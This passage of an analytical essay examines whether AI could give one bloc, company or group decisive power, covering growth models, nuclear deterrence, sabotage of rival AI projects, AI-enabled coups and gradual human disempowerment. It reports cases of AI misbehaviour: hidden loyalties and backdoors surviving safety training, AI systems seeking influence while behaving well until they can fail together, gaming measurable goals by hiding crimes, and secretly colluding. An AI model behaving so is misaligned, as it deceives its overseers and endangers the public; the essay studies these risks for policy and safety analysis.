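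At the other end, −0.30 may understate copying. At that rate, a fourfold lead in technology takes more than two years to fall to twofold, whereas AI followers have recently matched leaders' earlier models within four to ten months. Those lags don't measure how fast a gap closes, because the leaders kept improving. But if a fourfold lead fell to twofold in about four months, *λx* would be about −2. The flywheel case would still pass the learning loop's test (0.81 against 0.4) but would fail the hardware loop's (0.09 against 0.2), so the lead would shrink once hardware became scarce.

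Nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for advanced AI either. A *β* of 0.9 means that a bloc with twice the deployment would make its technology almost twice as good as its rival's within a year, by learning from use alone. That seems high, given how quickly extra data can stop helping. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* shows uneven use of Claude, which fits the idea that richer blocs deploy more AI but doesn't show that their technology improves faster as a result.

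Sytsma tested his invented cases by raising or lowering important numbers by 20%. Almost every case kept the same kind of outcome. This shows that the outcomes don't depend heavily on his exact numbers, but not that the numbers are realistic.

### Labour, trade and accidents

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a bloc can keep adding useful workers as long as it can run more AI. If some jobs still need people, the benefit of extra AI eventually falls. If AI and people are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the formula in Sytsma's appendix implies that a bloc with one AI worker per person has half the effective labour that unlimited AI could give it. Deployment alone could then never put a leader more than twofold ahead of that bloc. With fast capital, a hundredfold income gap would require the leader's technology to be at least fifty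 times as productive.

Sytsma argues that imperfect substitution doesn't rule out a decisive economic advantage. The example supports this, since a technology gap could still grow without limit. But imperfect substitution weakens the two loops, because both rely on deployment to improve technology or raise income.

The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, and it has no third countries, so it can't show the follower gaining allies or the leader losing them. It measures income per person and ignores population, even though Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world depends on a bloc's total size. If the follower had four times as many people as the leader, a hundredfold gap in income per person would be a 25-fold gap in total output.

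Trade could help the follower even if it developed no AI of its own. *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD working paper that models many countries and industries over the next decade, finds that countries slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports made with it. It also finds that knowledge from abroad can help these countries adopt AI, though they need to use it widely themselves to stay competitive. In the paper's central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person. Over ten years, a country at the top of that range would gain only about 9% on one at the bottom. These estimates don't rule out Sytsma's results, because he assumes much more capable AI.

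*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates China and the United States using a different model, in which the follower can catch up. The United States keeps a steady lead when AI mainly assists people. When AI agents produce goods and services independently, their number and ability matter more, and China could narrow the gap or overtake by increasing both. Sytsma's hardware loop could also favour China if China became better than the United States at building data centres and putting AI to use.

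Finally, Sytsma assumes that the AI systems work reliably and stay under human control. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should consider the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption as well as the gains from AI. A country better prepared for these problems could outperform the one that developed the best systems first. Sytsma's equations don't include such harm from rapid deployment, so they may overstate the benefit of moving fast.

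### From blocs to companies

Sytsma's result about blocs doesn't apply directly to companies. In his hardware loop, a poorer follower can afford fewer chips, but a company that is behind can raise money from investors who expect it to catch up, as Anthropic did from Amazon and Google. Employees and methods also move more easily between two companies in California than between rival countries, which should make *λx* more negative.

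Companies can also lose customers much faster than countries lose their economies. When customers leave, the company loses income for the hardware loop and experience for the learning loop. A better model may not be enough to keep customers. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman expects the best model to matter for cybersecurity and espionage, but he expects the wider economy to depend more on how people use AI at work.

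Other differences could make a company's lead last longer, such as its ability to buy up scarce chips or refuse sales that would help its rivals.

The equations treat each bloc as a single economy and don't show who controls the income inside it. A bloc could gain a decisive economic advantage while its companies kept overtaking one another, or while one of them took most of the gains.

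## Military force, cyberattack and seizure of the state

A bloc could be a hundred times as rich as its rivals and still be unable to give them orders. To dominate them, it would also have to defeat or frighten them, and they would have good reason to resist together.

### When weaker states unite against a leader

Scholars of international relations call this resistance *balancing*. States build up their own forces or form alliances to stop a stronger state from dominating them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz expected states to do this even without shared values, because a state that helps the strongest side win will then be at that side's mercy. European powers formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815, and the last two removed Napoleon from power. A spread-out economy should make balancing easier, because more countries have the money and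 technology to contribute.

The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a rule in 1916 that shows how much unity matters. If every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. A leader with 40 units then has a strength of 1,600. Six weaker states with 10 units each have a strength of 3,600 if they fight together, and they win with about 45 units left. If the leader fights them one at a time, it beats all six and has about 32 left.

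The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BC and founded the first Chinese empire. Napoleon also benefited from divided opponents. Prussia made a separate peace with France in 1795 and stayed out of the next two coalitions, so Napoleon could defeat Austria in 1805 and Prussia in 1806. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined more than 2,000 years of history, mostly outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency towards a balance of power.

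Explosive growth would make delay in forming a coalition more dangerous. If the leader grew from 40 units to 80 in a year while the other six countries stood still, it would have more than all of them combined. The others also have to notice the threat. A country that builds warships gives its neighbours years of warning, but one that runs a better model on its existing chips may give almost none. And countries whose banks and hospitals rent the leader's AI could lose access to it the day they joined a coalition. So although broad automation gives weaker states more to fight with, it also gives them more reason not to join.

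### What nuclear weapons still prevent

A nuclear-armed state can deter conquest without allies or equal technology. To do so, it needs a *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how AI might affect such deterrence in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't push Russia very far on matters such as its territory or the survival of its government. In such disputes, willingness to risk nuclear war matters more than wealth.

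To escape this limit, a leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets. An attacker with a 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines would have only a 60% chance of finding all ten, if the chances were independent. A breakthrough that worked on every submarine would improve those odds, but missing even one could be disastrous, because a submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

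Missile launchers on trucks are more exposed to detection by AI. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and military parades provide pictures for training an AI to recognise the vehicles. But cheap countermeasures such as netting, decoys and faster trucks would make it harder to be sure of finding every launcher.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A bunker 700 metres underground protects leaders from missiles but not from the loss of their communications. However, the attacker can't test its malware on the real target, and some states have prepared for losing contact with their forces. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

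Missile defence would also have to be nearly perfect. A system that stopped 95% of 300 warheads would let 15 through.

The danger from AI progress depends partly on whether rivals can adapt as quickly as the leader improves. They would probably notice an ocean-wide network of new sensors being built, but they might not know their weapons were vulnerable if the leader instead became much better at analysing data it already collected. Even then, the leader's government would have to trust an untested system enough to risk the country's survival on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to subdue the Soviet Union.

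These are strong reasons to doubt that a modest lead in AI would end nuclear deterrence. They are weaker if the leader is decades ahead in technology, because nobody can predict what methods it would have. Deterrence also directly protects only the nine countries with nuclear weapons, and perhaps allies they would risk a nuclear war to defend. It depends little on economic power being spread out, since North Korea can deter an invasion despite its tiny economy.

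### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that expects AI to make its nuclear weapons useless has a reason to act first, as the bargaining model of war predicts for any side that is losing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a proposal for deterrence on this, called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the others through AI, because each would expect its rivals to disable its project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

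The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but under nuclear deterrence states threaten revenge after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that major states can already carry out this threat, because the largest data centres are hard to put underground, most AI companies have poor security, and chip supply chains are easy to disrupt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites precedents for such sabotage, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

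AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could monitor rivals' AI projects well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves few outward signs. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Poor information could lead a state to miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose one of 100 large data centres housed such a bid. If spies had a 90% chance of recognising it and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, fewer than one in six of their alarms would be real. Broad automation would make the problem worse by adding many data centres that do ordinary work.

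Critics also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals could still use gradual sabotage to slow the project and steer it towards less dangerous methods. The country could protect itself, but this would use resources and show that it was determined to go ahead.

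But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes and be dangerously unstable.

There may also be too little time to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that plans to stop AI projects by force depend on others being able to detect dangerous progress while they can still interrupt it. David Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years according to most projections. Critics including Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the threat itself, because the United States and China are only months apart and neither may be able to gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn even a lead of months into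 an overwhelming one.

MAIM is better suited to deterring a sudden bid for dominance than a slow one. Fully automated AI research is at least recognisable, so rivals could agree to forbid it. But a country that doubled its robot output every year might eventually outgrow all others without ever taking a step that seemed worth a war.

### Whether defences would improve too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 reply to *AI 2027* that weaker actors might not need to threaten the leader if they could protect themselves. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

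In the scenario's worse ending, AI systems kill most people with engineered diseases and use drones against the survivors. Buterin objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes far more powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if AI could cover the countryside with robot factories by 2030, slightly weaker AI could surely equip buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect new diseases. He also expected cybersecurity to favour defenders eventually, because they can use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. AI assistants on people's own devices could help them resist manipulation.

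If Buterin is right, followers don't have to match the leader, because weaker technology can be enough for defence. For example, an outbreak in which each patient infects four others stops growing if two measures each halve transmission. Buterin saw this as a reason to spread defensive technology widely instead of hoping that one well-meaning project would win.

Defences against AI systems might not be independent of those systems. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems already advise the American and Chinese governments and run much of their industry and armed forces, and the two countries' systems secretly cooperate. People couldn't rely on defences that those systems had designed. An AI that controlled an army could also attack with drones, which air filters don't stop.

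Attackers could also strike before defences are in place. AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to install it in hundreds of millions of buildings. Defenders got a head start with Mythos Preview only because Anthropic chose to give them one.

In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described a worst case in which one developer makes a sudden leap, quickly finds every other possible improvement and takes over. His case for defence is therefore much stronger if several independent developers stay close to the frontier. It also depends on somebody paying for the defences and installing them in time.

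### Taking over a state from inside

A balance of power between countries doesn't protect people from their own government, or from a small group that captures it. That group could be political leaders, military officers or executives of an AI company. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

Seizing a state has always required cooperation from many people. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB were among the leaders of a coup, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI could let a small group seize a state without the cooperation of so many people.

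The most open way to seize the state is to replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. An AI trained for complete obedience would carry out an illegal order that a person could refuse, leak or resign over. The Hugging Face incident suggests that AI systems without such training may not resist much either.

Competition among developers does little to prevent this, because the government chooses its suppliers and decides whom their systems must obey. If four developers will only sell systems that refuse illegal orders and a fifth has no such rule, the government can buy from the fifth. It could also adapt an open-weight model itself.

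A *hidden loyalty*, in which a system is trained to secretly serve one person or group while appearing to serve its official owner, is harder to notice. A company executive, a rogue employee or a foreign spy could do the training. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to have hidden harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. A disloyal system that helped to build its successor might pass the loyalty on.

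A government that buys from several competing developers can have their systems check one another, although different models often make the same mistakes. Each supplier would also control a smaller part of the state. But more suppliers give plotters more chances to compromise one. If each of five independent suppliers has a 5% chance of selling a system with a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The chance that three or more do is only about 0.1%, and those three would also have to serve the same plotters. Having many suppliers is therefore safer only if a coup needs most of the state's systems, and could be more dangerous if control of one military command is enough.

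The third route to seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into networks or develop weapons. Competition among developers weakens this route more than the others, because if other developers have comparable systems, courts, legislators and loyal officers can use them to detect the plot and resist it. But developers sometimes keep their best models private for months, which is long enough for a coup, since one can succeed in days. A single national AI project would remove the protection that competition provides, unless people outside the plot had access to the project's systems.

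*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. Developers could adopt some of these measures themselves, but a head of state who wanted obedient systems could order the measures removed. Stopping that would take a court or legislature with the right to inspect the government's AI, experts who understood it, and armed forces that would still enforce the law against the head of state.

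## Economies with many powerful actors in which humans still lose control

People could lose control even if courts and loyal soldiers defeated every coup, no country conquered another, and five AI developers kept overtaking one another for decades. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without a takeover by any one AI, if companies, governments and armies gradually stopped needing people. It explains how AIs as a group could leave humans behind even if none of them pulled ahead of the other AIs, which was Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson.

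### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, sue or refuse to buy something. They also do so without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence is more important, and easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies sell coffee because people like it and earn the money to buy it. If AI did most of the work, by default less money would reach people, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would also lose their force.

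Humans can lose control even if no company wants that to happen. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over accounting, fewer will train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend rights. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, the government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. Protest would be a weaker threat, because automated police could predict and break up unrest. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to write and interpret laws and to report on whether those laws worked.

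Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Ideas survive when people pass them on, and ideas that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear with those communities. Davidson praises this point in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and adds that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea that harmed people could keep spreading.

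In one small example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile persona called Sydney in early 2023. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people spread Sydney because they found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence about a culture in which human audiences no longer matter. The cultural part of the argument is the most speculative.

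### Why the checks between institutions might fail

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence the governments we expect to regulate them, and governments can influence the voters we expect to discipline them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

Fixing a problem in one institution can also make people more dependent on another. Suppose AI takes over most jobs, and a government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens who used to fund the government now live on its payments. A ruling party that feared losing an election could threaten to cut those payments. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they see.

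The tobacco case also shows that checks can eventually work. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11% do now, but that decline took more than half a century. If AI companies doubled in size every year or two, they could become far more powerful before such a slow correction took effect.

### Three related accounts

Christiano gave an earlier account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use AI to reduce reported crime, but the AI may hide crimes or discourage complaints if that works better than preventing crime. Investors may use growing profits from their companies to try to improve the world, while their advisers mislead them about the results. People could correct such failures at first, but they would eventually need AI to find them, and they would have to judge that AI by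 results that are easy to measure too.

In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. These systems would do well in training, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They might behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war or a major cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, with military leaders discovering that their automated forces ignore an order.

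The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a hypothetical "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Competing companies automate their managers, then their engineers and other workers. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mainly with one another because they close deals faster. These firms supply people with cheap goods for years, so no court sees any harm to consumers. By the time people realise that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them too heavily to shut them down. The firms eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

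Humans lose control in all three versions of Critch's story, although different jobs are automated first and different institutions fall behind. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to stop one member. Similarly, making one company's AI safe may achieve little if competition rewards the others for continuing.

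Firms could harm their owners even if each firm's AI faithfully served that firm's owners, because the damage each firm does may fall mostly on other firms' owners. Suppose each of 1,000 firms can earn an extra $5 million by using more water, which does $10 million of damage, spread evenly among the owners of all the firms. Each firm's own owners bear only $10,000 of the damage it does, so a faithful AI would recommend going ahead. If every firm does so, each group of owners gains $5 million and loses $10 million. But this is an ordinary pollution problem, and governments have often solved those. Critch's ending would require them to fail for a long time.

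Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Governments that rely on oil or minerals for revenue often neglect their people because they don't need to tax productive workers. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn most of their income from AI to have an even stronger incentive to neglect people. Oil runs out, and oil states still need some people to run the industry and the army, but AI could keep improving and replace those people too.

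| Account | What weakens people's control | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Institutions stop needing people | Institutions run largely by AI |
| *What failure looks like*, first half | AI pursues measurable substitutes for what people want | Nobody in particular |
| *What failure looks like*, second half | AI systems that seek influence spread | Those AI systems |
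| Critch's production web | Competition rewards firms that remove people | A network of automated firms |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Owners of AI stop gaining from investing in others | A few states and companies, at least at first |

These differences affect which remedies would help. Better training of AI systems addresses both halves of Christiano's account, but it could leave the intelligence curse untouched. Even a perfectly obedient AI is a problem for everyone else if it serves a ruler who, like the ruler of an oil state, doesn't depend on citizens' work.

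### What the oil states show

The record of oil states is more mixed than the term "resource curse" suggests. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. Deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

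Eibl and Hertog explain the difference mainly by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's sultan was fighting a communist-backed rebellion in the early 1970s, so he had a strong reason to win people over. Their explanation makes the AI version of the curse look worse, because automated police and soldiers could remove rulers' fear of rebellion as well as their need for workers.

Norway is a more hopeful case. It gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and has a savings fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. So it may matter a great deal whether a country has strong democratic institutions before AI takes over most work.

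Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and a rise towards the levels of resource states would be a warning sign. But Norway's 30% is close to the roughly one third that the Democratic Republic of Congo gets from mining, so revenue sources alone don't show whether a country shares its wealth.

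### How people's share of wealth could shrink

People could become much richer and still lose most of their economic influence. Suppose humans hold 90% of the world's wealth and it grows by 20% a year. AI-run firms that no person owns hold the other 10%, and their wealth grows by 30%. After *t* years, the human share is

90 × 1.2ᵗ / (90 × 1.2ᵗ + 10 × 1.3ᵗ)

After 20 years, people are about 38 times as rich as they were, but their share has fallen to 64%. It drops below half after about 27 years.

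AI-run firms' wealth can grow faster than people's even if the firms are no better at investing. If both groups earn 30% on their wealth, but people spend a third of their earnings on living expenses and the firms reinvest everything, human wealth grows at 20% and the firms' wealth at 30%.

The result depends on who owns the AI-run firms. Today people own nearly all companies, directly or through pension funds, charities and governments. If people owned 60% of the AI-run firms and kept that stake, their share would fall more slowly and never drop below 60%.

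| Year | Human share if people own none of the AI-run firms | Human share if people own 60% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 80% | 92% |
| 20 | 64% | 86% |
| 30 | 45% | 78% |
| 50 | 14% | 66% |

If people owned all of the firms, their share would stay at 100%. Taxes could also stop the decline. If people owned none of the firms, a 30% tax on the firms' gains would hold the human share at 90%, as long as people saved everything they received. But someone would have to keep collecting the tax from firms with a growing reason to resist it.

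### Which people would own the wealth

Even if humans owned everything, a few people might own most of it. Most families now live mainly on wages, and several economists expect full automation to shrink the share of income that comes from wages.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all essential work. The cost of AI again limits wages, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Early wage growth may be misleading. In simulations by Korinek and Suh, which Drago and Laine reproduce, wages rise for a while because the tasks that still need people become more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. If some tasks can never be automated, wages fall sharply but later recover.

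Drago and Laine also summarise Barnett's reasons for thinking wages could fall below what a person needs to live. A very large supply of AI workers would make machines and buildings scarce compared with labour, so their owners would take more of the income. Landowners could also take more, because nobody can make more land.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel examine how full automation would affect inequality. Today rich families need other people's labour, which gives those people a share of the income. Once machines can do all the work, whoever saves more or earns higher returns can keep growing richer relative to everyone else indefinitely. Trammell and Patel argue that preventing extreme inequality would probably require steep taxes on capital, and international cooperation to stop owners from moving it abroad.

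The earlier figures can describe this too. If rich investors with access to the best AI companies hold the 10% of wealth that grows at 30% a year, and everyone else holds the 90% that grows at 20%, the investors will own 86% of all wealth after 50 years. This is plausible, since ordinary savers couldn't buy shares directly in OpenAI or Anthropic while both companies were private.

Owning capital may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats had most of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those aristocrats stayed rich and kept their estates, however, which suggests that early owners could lose control and still live well.

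### Whether people could own AI-run firms and delegate to them

Shareholders already delegate almost everything to managers, and they usually still get their dividends. People could delegate to AI in the same way, and AI managers might serve them better than human executives who pay themselves too much.

People who delegate decisions stay in control only if they can notice and reverse bad ones. A pension fund can dismiss a chief executive because its staff can read the accounts and hire someone else. If AI systems write the accounts, audit them and recommend the replacement, the fund has the same legal rights but is less able to use them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that even if each AI does what its user wants, people will voluntarily keep handing over power until AIs control most resources. He thinks humans would then be unlikely to survive for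 long.

Governments that delegate work to AI officials must also decide whom those officials should obey. If an AI official obeys only the president, one person gains powers that thousands of human officials used to limit. If it serves the state and decides for itself what the state needs, people may be unable to correct it. A workable design would probably have to divide the authority to instruct AI officials among several institutions, much as constitutions divide authority over human officials.

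### Whether AI advisers could protect people's interests

A trustworthy AI could read every contract, law and company report on its user's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their suggestions because a delegate could keep up with an economy that moves too fast for a person to follow.

In the discussion under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a partial loss of human control would not last. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo most of the manipulation. If they could no longer do that, they would lose nearly everything. Shulman could also imagine AIs taking over the United States and China while people still controlled Japan's AI systems and robot army. Christiano said his median expectation was that people would train AI to follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

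Shulman's argument is strong against Christiano's account, because better AI directly addresses misleading measurements. It is weaker against Critch's, because every adviser in the water example is already trustworthy, and the problem is that none of the owners gains by holding back alone. Advisers could still help by negotiating an agreement among all 1,000 groups of owners, which people might find too slow or expensive to arrange on their own, but the agreement would need a government willing to enforce it.

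A person whose AI adviser costs $20 a month may be bargaining with a company that spends millions on its own AI. And because a provider can change every copy of a model at once, millions of people could lose a loyal adviser on the same day.

### Whether voters would step in

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas real technological change has provoked movements, counter-movements and conflict. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will soon take everyone's job could cause political upheaval long before it could.

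Epoch AI's forecast gives some support to this reply. If AI displaces many workers before it brings explosive growth, people will see the problem when strikes and votes have the most force, because employers will still need many workers and governments will still rely on people's taxes and obedience.

But opposition doesn't always succeed. The English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s were highly visible, and the government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Opponents of nuclear power did better in Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, but France and China kept theirs. Jedlička's mechanisms make a smooth decline less likely, but they could lead to a violent struggle or a badly designed law as easily as to a good law.

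Pensioners have kept their political influence without working. Rich democracies spend about 8% of national income on public pensions, and politicians are afraid to cut them. This suggests that votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. But pensioners are also protected because their children work, workers expect to become pensioners themselves, and police officers and soldiers have parents of their own. Full automation would weaken these other protections, so people would have to rely more on their votes.

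### Whether losing relative power matters

Barnett replies that people could accept a smaller share. He cares more about whether they are rich and legally secure than about whether they remain the most powerful group, and in the wealth example they are 38 times as rich after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this *relative* disempowerment from *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. But they still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people would no longer decide how most of the world's resources are used.

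When humans' share of wealth shrinks, they can also become poorer in absolute terms, because some goods, such as land, are in fixed supply. Total wealth in the example grows about 54-fold in 20 years, while human wealth grows 38-fold. If land prices rise as much as total wealth, humans can buy 28% less land than before, and 84% less after 50 years. People would have plenty of films, medicines and robots, but tenants might be unable to afford a home or locally grown food. People who already owned land would be safe for as long as the law protected their ownership.

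Barnett's position therefore depends more on legal security than on growth. People with 14% of the world's wealth could live extremely well as long as AI-run institutions kept respecting the law, but they would have much less power to defend it.

### What researchers have tested so far

Nobody has tested the whole mechanism, because no economy has yet automated most of its work. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could detect it, such as labour's share of income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for people to understand.

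Labour markets offer the most direct evidence, and they show only small changes. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites Stanford research which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%, but found no widespread displacement. Employers may have hired fewer young people for other reasons, and Tawil notes that other researchers dispute the effect of AI.

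Tawil also describes widely differing forecasts. Some experts expect AI to replace much office work within about a decade. Others think unreliable systems and slow-moving companies will make the change take several decades, and a third group expects AI to create more work than it removes. About 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. If most new jobs continue to need people, institutions will too, and the premise of the argument for gradual disempowerment would be false.

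*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. A company that trained its model to maximise ratings could therefore make the problem worse, which fits Christiano's worry about measurable goals. The study doesn't show that people are losing influence over companies or governments.

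### Competition makes restraint harder

If people decided that AI was taking over too much, they could require human approval for important decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, or tax AI companies heavily. Each measure would sacrifice some economic output, and whoever adopted it alone would lose the most. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one accepts growth of 20% a year to keep people in charge while the other grows at 30%. After 20 years, the cautious country's economy would be a fifth the size of its rival's.

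In all of the accounts, a country that restrains AI on its own risks falling behind the others. In *What failure looks like*, states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or become insignificant. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will depend on international coordination and will probably only buy time.

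More competitors make an agreement harder to keep. If each of five countries has an independent 90% chance of honouring it, the chance that all of them do is 59%. With 20 countries, it is 12%. A few small defectors may not ruin an agreement, but with explosive growth they might not stay small for long.

Competition among many powerful actors protects people against a tyrant, but it also makes it harder for those actors to stop automating together when each would lose by stopping alone. A world government or a single dominant company could order a slowdown everywhere, but nobody could make it do so or stop it from using its position for something worse.

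The trade-off is less severe if countries can restrain AI without giving one of them control over the rest. An agreement needs a way to detect cheating and to impose penalties that outweigh the gains from it. Controlling the supply of advanced chips might provide both, because few companies make the chips or the machines that produce them. If several governments had to approve large sales jointly, they could limit how fast any country expanded its AI capacity, and no single government could use the system to favour itself. That would work only until someone built an independent supply of chips, which China is already trying to do.
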